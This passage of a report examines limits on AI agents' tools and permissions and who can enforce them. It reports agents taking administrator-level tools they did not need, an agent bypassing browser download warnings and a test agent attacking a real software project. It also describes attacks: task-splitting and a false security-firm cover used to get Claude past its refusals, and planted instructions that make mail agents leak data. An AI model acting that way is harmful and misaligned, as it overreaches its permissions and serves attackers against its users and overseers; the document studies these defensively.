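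*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that when Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus refused, they almost always refused at the first step. A model that refused whole tasks when working alone almost never refused when another model split up the tasks and gave it the pieces. This suggests that a check at the start is not enough if the agent receives only part of the goal.

*SEAM* (2026) tested the explanation with tasks whose harm no single screen revealed. For example, an agent might need to combine a guest's allergy, a dish's ingredients and the name on an order, each from a different page, to recognize the danger. Computer-use agents carried out such harmful tasks. To measure how much the need to combine facts contributes to these failures, the benchmark also includes versions that state the danger in one sentence and leave every page unchanged. The user in these tasks had no harmful intent,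 so the test measures whether an agent notices a danger, which is somewhat different from whether it refuses a malicious user.

Small steps cannot explain all the missing refusals, because 167 of the 219 GAP cases that remained under safety-focused instructions involved only one forbidden call. Agents also refused less with terminal commands than with the smaller actions of a mouse and keyboard, which is the opposite of what we would expect if small steps reduced refusals.

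Diluted context also cannot be the whole explanation. Rodríguez and colleagues found differences in the models' internal activity just before the first word of the response, before any tool had returned anything. Long outputs and small steps may reduce refusals further as a task continues, but part of the drop occurs as soon as the model is given the tools.

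## Narrowing tools and permissions

A model can refuse in words and still request the forbidden tool call, so a dependable limit has to be enforced outside the model. Computer security researchers dealt with a similar problem in ordinary programs decades before language models, and most proposals for limiting agents borrow from their work.

### Least privilege

The basic rule is least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. The rule mainly serves to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also means that after a misuse, investigators need to examine only the few programs that held the privilege.

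*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an e-mail. The agent needs to read one message. If it can also send, forward and delete mail, a single mistake can do harm unrelated to the task.

Most agents break this rule. According to *PRISM* (2026), a system for identifying the tools a task requires, mainstream agents receive every connected tool for the whole session, so the harness makes no later decisions about access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them broad tools and passwords at the start.

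Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion. When a developer leaves a necessary call off a list of permitted calls, the agent fails and somebody complains, but nobody may notice that a dangerous call is missing from a list of forbidden ones until the agent uses it. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object.

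### The confused deputy

Some programs need broad access for one purpose while serving users who should not have that access. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own folder so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

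The compiler could change that file even though the user had no right to. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from both the user and its own folder permission, and it could not specify which one it was using.

An e-mail agent can make the same mistake. A stranger who sends the user a message cannot open the user's mailbox, but the agent can. If the message contains an instruction to forward a private conversation, the agent may follow it using the user's access. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The agent is in a worse position than the compiler because the model reads the user's request and the stranger's text in the same context window, while the compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names.

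Tymshare first tried adding rules. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission created security problems in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs with a good reason for their access.

### Object capabilities

Hardy's preferred solution was the object capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. ("Capability" here is unrelated to its use in "dangerous capability".) The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass it to the compiler as the output file.

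*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that can both copy a file. The first, *cp*, receives two file names, so it needs access to every file the user might name. The second, *cat*, can receive two files that the user's shell has already opened, in which case it needs no other access.

For the spreadsheet agent, the harness could open one workbook and supply a tool that works only on that workbook. A cell might contain an instruction to open the payroll file, but knowing the file's name would not be enough to open it. The access can also be temporary. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes handing out a go-between that forwards requests to the real object and that its creator can switch off later.

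Object capabilities do not help once the agent legitimately has everything an attack needs. If the agent's job requires both a confidential workbook and a way to e-mail customers, a planted instruction can still make it use the two together.

### Kinds of limit

The simplest way to limit an agent is to remove a tool. If an e-mail agent has no sending tool, no message can make it call one, provided the harness also rejects requests for tools the agent hasn't been given. But removing a tool doesn't block other routes to the same effect. An agent with a browser could still send e-mail through the user's webmail.

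A developer can also replace a general tool with a specific one, such as an "update column" call in place of a shell. This rules out everything the specific tool's code cannot do. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo et al., 2026), a report from a Brazilian software company, describes an editing tool that replaces one piece of text at a time, because models often drop parts of a long file when they rewrite it whole. A specific tool can still do harm, and tools like those in Incalmo can do a great deal of it.

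If the agent has to keep a tool, the harness can restrict the tool's arguments or targets. Allowing mail only to addresses inside the company stops the agent from writing to outsiders, though it can still send a colleague something harmful. An agent can also get around limits on amounts, as the model in the simulated bank did when it split a $2,000 transfer into two permitted ones.

Read-only access prevents the agent from changing or deleting anything through that tool. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found one, AutoCodeRover, whose model looks for a fault with eight search tools that cannot change the code, before a separate phase writes the repair. Read-only access does not protect secrets if the agent has another way to pass on what it reads, and the agent can still read planted instructions. *Authorization Architectures* therefore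 treats limiting the data a tool returns as a separate control, for example by removing sensitive fields.

The harness can also show the model only the tools that the current step needs, so a planted instruction can't make it use any others during that step. Prometheus, another agent in Rombaut's sample, has five file tools in its editing step and only one tool in the step that checks a repair. But that one tool runs commands, so the checking step may well let the model do more than the editing step does.

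Finally, the harness can check each call before running it. Google's Gemini CLI does this with rules much like Claude Code's. OpenAI's Codex CLI has a second model score each call's risk from 0 to 100 and blocks calls that score above 80. Such checks can consider the arguments and the circumstances, but they can miss harm that develops over several calls. Users may also turn off checks that ask for their approval. Pinto and colleagues found that developers began by approving every edit and command, then switched to autonomous mode as they gained confidence.

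### What the allowed calls achieve together

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, meaning what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can cause through other programs. Authority corresponds closely to an agent's reach. If *R*(*A*) is an agent's reach with a set of tools *A*, then adding another set *B* gives

*R*(*A* ∪ *B*) ⊇ *R*(*A*) ∪ *R*(*B*)

Combined sets of tools can do everything each set can do alone, and often more. This causes the composition problem, in which an agent passes every permission check and still e-mails out what it has read. The problem can also arise between agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions held by several agents in a company can combine. One agent might read a confidential document and pass the text to another that can send mail.

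Overlapping tools cause a related problem. At Zup, blocking one tool achieved little while the agent could still do the same thing through the shell. Pinto and colleagues concluded that they had to set rules for all the tools together. Their report describes one company's experience and does not measure the effect.

It makes sense to restrict whatever all the harmful combinations have in common. If an agent has ten ways to read confidential data and only one way to send anything out, restricting the outgoing route prevents more leaks than removing nine of the reading tools.

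Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, track data for this purpose. Their system attaches to each piece of data a set of permitted destinations, *D*. When a tool combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the result may go only where both could go:

*D*(result) = *D*(*x*) ∩ *D*(*y*)

If a contract may be sent only to internal mail and a press release may be sent anywhere, a summary of both may be sent only to internal mail. No chain of tool calls can add a permitted destination. The protection covers only data movements that the checking program can observe, and it depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. A shell is hard to cover because one command can move data in many ways before anything returns to the harness.

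### Hiding risky tools until someone authorises them

Iyer and Babu's system shows the model only the next tools it needs, and it hides a risky tool until the necessary authorisation exists. Each tool comes with a description of what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which authorisations it needs. The harness uses these descriptions to find a path to the user's goal, with a penalty for risky tools. The model then sees the set

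*V* = {*t* ∈ *F* : *t* is low-risk, or α(*t*) ⊆ *s*}

Here *F* contains the next tools on the path, α(*t*) is the set of authorisations that tool *t* needs, and *s* is the set of facts established so far. For example, the sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. Text from an e-mail or file must never be able to create an authorisation.

The researchers tested this on 182 tasks, using 100 simulated tools for mail, calendars and files. For 80 of the tasks, they also planted instructions in three different wordings, for a total of 240 attacks. The agent in the main test was a script that obeyed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible. It completed all the ordinary tasks under each of the conditions below.

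| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool on the path | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next tool on the path, once authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

Choosing tools by keyword hid about 90% of the risky ones but stopped none of the attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still available. The last two rows have almost the same number of risky tools but very different results, so the number of tools is a poor guide to safety, as it was with Incalmo.

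For each of seven language models, including Claude Opus 4, 25% of attacks succeeded with the path filter alone and none succeeded with the authorisation rule. The experiment's design largely explains why the results were identical. The 25% comes from 20 of the 80 tasks, in which the researchers had built a risky shortcut, and the harness made models pick a tool where the service supported this. The zero follows almost directly from the authorisation rule, since a model cannot call a tool that the harness withholds.

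The authorisation rule increased average token use by 17%. It did not reduce task completion at the recommended setting, but with a lower penalty for risk, completion fell to 89%. At that lower penalty, the harness selected the risky shortcuts, which were never authorised, so half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed.

When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge an authorisation, the attack rate returned to 25%. The system also does not stop bad arguments from being passed to an authorised tool. In their example of replying to an e-mail, reading the message confirms the recipient, which can make the sending tool available. If an attacker wrote the message, they could still influence the reply's contents.

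### Agents that take more access than they need

An agent can use more privileges than it needs even when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models a choice of six simulated tools in each of 544 scenarios. All six could do the job, but three had more access than it required. The lower-privilege tools could return temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. The researchers recorded whether a model used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while a suitable lower-privilege one was still available.

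Six models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a higher-privilege tool after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. A person might do the same after two failures, and this is sometimes reasonable. The danger is that an unreliable connection can be enough to make an agent use administrator access.

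Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their use of unnecessary privileges. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessary privileges rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's use of them fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Telling models to prefer minimal privileges reduced unnecessary use, but less so once tools began to fail.

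Yang, Bu and colleagues then trained models to try the lower-privilege tools first. Qwen3-8B took unnecessary access in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%, and a smaller Qwen model that reasons before acting had the lowest rate, 18.9%. The three retrained models lost little general ability, keeping between 95.8% and 100.2% of their earlier scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use. Training only reduced unnecessary access, but if a task never needs administrator access, leaving that tool out prevents its misuse completely.

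### Comparing each call with the user's request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call immediately before it runs. The harness works out from the user's request which effects the agent is allowed to cause, on which targets and within what budget. Text that the model reads or writes cannot widen these permissions. One check compares the call's effects with the permissions. Another traces whether secrets or untrusted text could have influenced the call, and can block it if the effect would be unsafe.

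The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. The table gives results for AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, and includes CaMeL, an earlier defence that controls data flow according to a trusted plan. Attack rates are for the most successful group of attacks.

| Model | Measure | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Attacks that succeeded | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
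| | Tasks completed | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attacks that succeeded | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| | Tasks completed | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Attacks that succeeded | 100% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| | Tasks completed | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

Across the benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Its worst result in the main comparison was on one version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-luna, compared with 50.5% without a defence. The researchers also let an attacker search for instructions that would get past the defence. The search succeeded on 21 of 30 forbidden targets without PACE and on none with it, although zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 11%.

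Attack rates mean little without task completion rates. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack on two of the models, but those models also completed no tasks.

PACE reduced task completion by less than three percentage points on the full benchmarks. The loss was much larger in a separate analysis of 1,167 cases, in which Li and colleagues switched parts of PACE on and off with the Qwen model. On the AgentDyn tasks in this sample, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The sample had a different mix of tasks from the full benchmarks, so the reduction in completion from the same defence can vary greatly with the work.

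In the same analysis, the type of check affected how many tasks the agent completed. On the AgentDojo cases, tracing influence alone stopped all the attacks but cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, because outside text influences much of what a useful agent does. Comparing effects with the user's request also stopped all the attacks, and the agent still completed 64.6% of tasks.

Li and colleagues also prove that a stricter version of PACE blocks certain routes from untrusted text to unsafe effects, under assumptions about how accurately the tools are described. The proof does not fully cover the version used in the experiments, which can restore a call that the influence check had blocked.

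### Misled agents and malicious users

Both PACE and Iyer and Babu's system assume that the user is honest and that the attacker is a stranger who plants misleading text. PACE derives its authority from the user's request, and Iyer and Babu assume that the attacker cannot change the user's goal. These assumptions fail when the user wants to break into a network, because the attacker then writes the request. A low attack rate on AgentDojo is therefore very weak evidence about whether an agent could carry out an intrusion for its own user.

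Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that the intruder on a shared computer may be an otherwise legitimate user. Some of the mechanisms that restrict outsiders can also restrict such a user, if the user's request does not determine what they allow. For example, withholding a tool or fixing its list of targets limits a malicious user as well as a stranger, as long as the user cannot change these settings.

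### The need for general tools

The main advantage of these limits is that they can hold even when a reworded request gets past a model's refusal. Iyer and Babu add that a reviewer can inspect a list of tools and authorisations in advance, but not everything a model might do.

The usual objection to narrowing tools is that useful agents need general ones. Rombaut found that all the coding agents whose models control the work can read, search, edit and run code, and one does all of this with a single shell tool. Pinto and colleagues call the shell the most useful and most dangerous tool in their agent. Developers cannot easily list in advance every command an unfamiliar repair will require, and Hardy's experience at Tymshare suggests that detailed restrictions will break legitimate work.

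One response is to keep the general tool and limit what it can affect, as with *cat* and its two open files. Five of the 13 agents in Rombaut's sample run commands inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Codex CLI instead uses the operating system to restrict access to files and the network. The model can still write any program, but the program can affect only what the environment exposes. These limits work only if they are set up correctly, as the router fault in Zero Energy demonstrated. Three of the agents in Rombaut's sample had no such isolation.

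Another option is to grant extra access only when a task turns out to need it. Codex CLI gives the model a tool for requesting more access during a session. This preserves flexibility, but somebody has to judge the requests, and frequent interruptions encourage people to approve everything. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people will apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use.

The small losses in the benchmarks also weaken the objection, but only for tasks like those tested. The researchers had described the tools and fixed the policies before the final tests, which is much easier for a known set of tasks than for requests that users have yet to make. *Authorization Architectures* argues that evaluations should also measure wrongly blocked calls, delays and the burden on users, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for this.

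The objection is weak for an agent that does one routine job, such as updating a price list, because a developer can work out what it needs. It is much stronger for an agent that repairs a company's live servers. That agent's job is to change the servers, so a container cannot separate it from them, and the developer has to rely more on checking individual commands.

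## Who is able to set the limits

Putting an agent in a container, restricting it to a list of permitted calls or hiding a tool from it works only while somebody maintains the restriction. If the people it is meant to constrain can install a different harness or add another tool, the restriction is only a default that they can override.

Suppose a hospital lets its staff use an agent to update appointments. One company developed the model, another wrote the harness, the hospital chose the tools, a supplier runs the records system, and a receptionist types the requests. All five can limit the agent in some way, but each can stop only certain people.

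### What each party controls

The model developer fully controls a tool only if it runs the tool itself. Anthropic does this for web search, web page fetching, a hosted environment for running code, and a tool that finds other tools. The vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run on their own systems. For the shell tool, Anthropic publishes only the request format, and the customer's program carries out the requests. Anthropic has trained Claude on the formats it publishes, so Claude uses these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. A developer can make some tools work especially well, but it can't prevent customers from adding others.

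The developer receives a description of every tool, but the customer writes it, so a tool described as updating an inventory could do something quite different.

The harness maker chooses the default tools, the permission system and the isolation, which protect users who keep them. However, a harness often runs on the user's own computer, where the user can change its settings or code. For example, Agashe and colleagues modified an existing harness called Prime Agent for ordinary research reasons and turned off a feature that lets it refine itself.

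The organisation that deploys the agent controls the machine, the network and the passwords. A hospital, for example, can give its agent a login that gives access to appointments but not medical histories, and a receptionist can't get around that limit by installing another harness. The hospital's administrators, however, can remove it.

The supplier of the records system sees only the requests that arrive, not the model or the harness, but it can reject a request regardless of what produced it. It is therefore the only party whose limits work against any agent with any tools. But it controls only its own system, and a request made with a stolen password looks much like a legitimate one.

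The receptionist normally controls only the wording of the request and perhaps the approval of some calls. But a user who pays for access to a model, writes a harness and installs their own tools is also the harness maker and the deploying organisation. Only the model developer and the owners of the services the agent contacts can still stop that person.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers took this position in a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

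The attackers chose the targets and built their own framework around Claude Code. They connected it to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to software. According to Anthropic's full report, they relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs for security testing. Their development work went mainly into connecting these programs rather than inventing new methods of attack.

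Anthropic's Claude Code has permission rules, but the attackers controlled the machine it ran on. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that they ran it on a Linux machine with security tools. They could therefore decide which tools to connect and which calls to allow. Such rules protect a user from an agent's mistakes but do little to protect anyone else from the user. Anthropic also could not have withdrawn the attack tools, because other people had written them and anyone could download them.

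The attackers couldn't simply remove the limit set by Claude's training to refuse, so they deceived the model. They claimed to work for a legitimate security company that was testing defences, and their framework divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. The framework kept track of the whole attack, while the model received only pieces of it, so the composition problem also arises at the developer's end.

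Anthropic ended the group's use of Claude through its control over accounts. The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. The bans worked whatever tools the attackers used, because every request still had to go to Anthropic's model, but they came too late for the organisations the group had already entered. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, so the bans could not stop the group from continuing with another company's model.

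Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. People still had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or described public information as secret. These errors may partly explain why the group failed against most of its targets, though the targets' defences may also have stopped it.

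### Attackers' tools after the campaign

A year later, it looked much less likely that the campaign was a special case that only a well-funded state group could manage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Publicly available frameworks now provide much of the software that the 2025 group had to build. Incalmo's designers had also released their code, although they meant it for testing defences.

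Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. About 80% of the attackers had used Claude Code. But risk scores did not differ significantly between attackers who used only the chat window, those who used only the programming interface and those who used only coding tools.

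This finding probably doesn't contradict the evidence that tools matter, because how someone reaches a model is a weak indicator of which tools they use with it. An API customer can build any harness, and a person with only a chat window can run the model's suggestions by hand. The finding is also limited because attackers chose their own route, and the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose methods it could classify in detail.

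The 2025 espionage group had the highest possible risk score, 100, although several low-risk attackers used more techniques. The group used 30, compared with a median of 16. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to how the group's software linked the techniques together, and they expect such software to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and the rest. If they are right, attackers build the most important part of the interface themselves, where the developer has no control over it.

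### Open-weight models

In the espionage case, the developer could at least close accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have that control. Anyone can download the parameters and run the model with any harness, and the developer receives no requests to monitor. A user can also retrain the model to refuse less. Companies that host open-weight models can set conditions for their own customers, but a customer can move to another host or run the model privately.

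Agent S4, a system from Agashe and colleagues at the company Simular, is an everyday example. The researchers used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, through the hosting company Parasail. They chose the harness and the tools, and the model's developer had no part in either choice.

The results, published in October 2026, also indicate how much such a choice can matter. On OSWorld V2, a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, Agent S4 completed 21.3%, while the same model completed 5.6% with a fixed interface of mouse, keyboard and screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% with a fixed interface, at an estimated $72.40 per task compared with $1.10 for Agent S4. The benchmark tests office tasks rather than attacks, and Opus might also have done better with other tools. Still, a small model that anyone can download matched a much more expensive one on this benchmark, and no developer could have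 prevented that by withholding tools.

### Agents that write their own interfaces

Agent S4 goes further than letting users choose the tools and has agents write them. One agent attempts 30 practice tasks with a set of tools. A second agent, which runs on the same model, checks the records of those attempts for wasted effort and apparent failures, then writes a revised set. For example, if the first agent keeps editing a spreadsheet one cell at a time, the second may write a tool that edits a whole range.

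The system repeats this 30 times, sometimes revising one earlier set of tools and sometimes combining two. It chooses which sets to build on by their scores on 15 separate tasks. The second agent never sees those tasks or the scores, which makes it harder to write tools that work only on those tasks. The researchers then freeze the best set and run the full benchmark.

Most of the improvement came before any of this started. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks.

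| Interface for Qwen3.8-27B | Tasks completed, out of 108 |
|---|---|
| Mouse, keyboard and screenshots | 6 |
| A harness that runs code, with no added tools | 17 |
| The same harness with 15 starter tools | 21 |
| The same harness with tools that agents developed | 23 |

Of the 17 additional tasks, 11 came with the change to a harness that runs code, 4 with the starter tools, and only 2 with the tools that agents wrote, a gain that could easily be luck. The 108 tasks also include the 15 that the researchers used to select the winning tools, which may slightly inflate the result.

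Some further evidence suggests that the agents' tools helped. In a separate run on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, agents completed 99 of 169 tasks with their own tools, up from 93 with the starter tools. On OSWorld V2, another version could test its tools in a spare virtual machine while writing them. This did not increase the number of completed tasks over the starter tools, but it raised the average score for partial progress from 44.9% to 51.1%. So self-written tools probably give a modest benefit, and the factor of 3.8 mostly reflects the value of being able to run code.

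The model and the harness were the same whether the agents used the starter tools or their own. The agents ran every new tool through the harness's existing code-execution tool, so in principle a new tool could do nothing that a program on that machine couldn't already do. The new tools gave the agents a higher-level interface, which may have raised their success rate, but the agents' permissions didn't change.

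A developer who reviews an agent's tools before release may find that it has different ones a week later. A rule in the harness about files, network addresses or accounts still applies to tools that nobody had thought of when writing it. But the harness also has to keep the agent from editing the rules, and Agashe and colleagues did not test whether an agent would try. Their agents also had broad permissions and could run Python and shell commands on a whole virtual machine, where they were already logged in to the accounts the tasks needed.

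Some barriers disappear when an agent changes its interface. In one task, the agent had to collect receipts from a simulated mailbox and match them to card charges on a simulated bank website. With mouse and keyboard, it opened the e-mails one at a time, clicked through five browser warnings about insecure downloads, and repeatedly scrolled and loaded more entries to find a charge. With the new tools, it used the session that was already logged in to request the data behind the web pages directly, and it downloaded the files with an ordinary command-line program.

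The agent needed no additional permission to read the mailbox or the bank records, but the browser's download warnings no longer applied because the agent wasn't downloading through the browser. A service owner therefore can't rely on a slow or awkward web page to limit an agent. Limits on what the account may request, or how often, apply with or without the browser if the owner enforces them on the server.

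### Restricting users instead of tools

Since developers can't control most tools, they have increasingly restricted who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI justifies this in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) by arguing that the same skill can help someone repair a network or break into it, so the risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model. It also noted that sophisticated harnesses were getting stronger abilities out of existing models by using more computation.

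In April 2026 OpenAI expanded its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets access.

In the same month, Anthropic started with a stricter limit, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive work because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The company explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. But less than three months after the limited release, it launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against misuse,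 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A small vetted group got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. In one respect this resembles giving one model two different sets of tools, since what a customer can do depends on which version they have. But Anthropic applies the safeguards on its side, so a customer can't remove them by writing a new harness.

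Strong safeguards may also block legitimate work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes this small gap to tasks where the safeguards were triggered, but it is a result from only one benchmark. Anthropic's published comparison gives cybersecurity scores only for Mythos 5.2, so readers can't tell from it how much the safeguards reduce the ability they target.

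Both companies now set levels of access by the type of work. The table combines the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with those in OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can get it | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks to test a network |
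| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Checking reported weaknesses, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests |

Higher tiers mostly change which tasks a model refuses. Anthropic relaxes its safeguards, and OpenAI offers "reduced refusals" and, in Daybreak Red, some specialised models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardened network when run without safeguards, OpenAI reduces refusals only for customers with Daybreak Red. Verified customers can still connect any tools they like. In terms of the earlier formula, these programmes mainly control whether a model attempts a task for a given user and have less effect on whether it succeeds.

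### How the two kinds of restriction compare

A restriction on users applies in every harness, because each request has to reach the developer's model, while a restriction on tools applies only in the harnesses that include it. Verifying users also lets legitimate security teams keep the abilities they need, which are the same ones attackers need. Removing a network scanner from the developer's own products would inconvenience defenders and barely affect an attacker who can download one.

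But verification only works if the verified customer is the one using the account. In one group of cases that Anthropic investigated, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it against other organisations for about three weeks. Their requests would have appeared to a developer to come from the legitimate customer.

To guard against this, Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods and to control outgoing network connections. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys in Defense Access either. If a Red Team or Specialized customer using the developer console exceeds its number of approved users, all its workspaces lose the additional access until it is back within the limit.

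Both programmes also give the customer's administrators some of the control. At OpenAI, reduced refusals are off by default even after approval, and an administrator has to enable them for particular roles or projects. A company with five security testers and a thousand other employees can therefore apply the principle of least privilege by giving only the testers the permissive version.

Verification can't establish what an approved user does with each request. A qualified tester could still attack a network without its owner's permission. Anthropic therefore asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also normally keeps data from the programme to look for misuse. Monitoring is harder when customers reach a model through another company's platform. OpenAI warns that it may then know less about the user, the environment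 and the purpose.

Some defenders will also fail to qualify. Individuals can't apply for the upper tiers at either company. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed other reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that a government could force it to hand over access. In it, Anthropic also promised to be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

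Both approaches apply when a verified company wants to build a product for its own customers. Anthropic accepts applications for what it calls constrained products, which customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. At present these must be for defensive work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own instructions to the model. The interface restriction can hold because the company runs the harness and its customers don't. Anthropic verifies the company, which is the only party that could remove the restriction, and requires it to keep the restriction in place.

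There is little public evidence yet about how well verification works. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. That is encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of that period, Mythos had few users, and the finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

### Governments and official standards

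A government can overrule all these arrangements. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The government lifted the order about three weeks later. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

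The order restricted who could use the models, regardless of what tools the models had. A developer can apply such a restriction only as precisely as it can identify its users. Anthropic shut out all its customers, including Americans, which suggests that it had no quick way to separate them by nationality.

Official guidance on agents' tools has been much less strict. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and addresses model developers. For the most capable models, it lists access to tools as one source of risk to consider, and limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. Developers who follow the code therefore have to consider tools that they mostly don't run, which they can do in tests before release but not in each customer's harness.

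In the United States, NIST had already classified agents' tools by function and access. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, aims to produce voluntary guidelines, support open protocols for agents, and fund research into how agents can prove their identity. A request for comments that spring covered how to constrain and monitor agents after deployment, according to the software vendor Aguardic. The law firm Pillsbury describes a separate NIST concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and sessions to gather views from banks, health care providers and schools.

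Work on identity would mostly help the owners of services. If the hospital's agent could prove its identity and whom it acts for, the records supplier could give it fewer rights than the receptionist has. The supplier would no longer have to treat every request made with her password as coming from her. This would also reduce the confused deputy problem, because the agent could show which authority it was using for each request.

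Physical equipment needs similar rules. Anthropic has begun to share with a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers a draft specification for agents that operate physical devices. Such standards work best between parties who want to cooperate. An attacker has no reason to label an agent honestly, so a service owner still has to decide how to handle requests without a label.

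## Choosing tools for dangerous-capability tests

Developers can't control most of the tools their customers connect to a model, so they have to judge before release how dangerous it could become with them. To test this, evaluators try to bring out the model's full ability by giving it good tools, suitable prompts and a large enough computing budget, which is called elicitation. This aim conflicts with the need to keep the test from harming anyone. In July 2026 AISI gave agents internet access to bring out their full ability, and one agent attacked a real software project.

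### What a failed test shows

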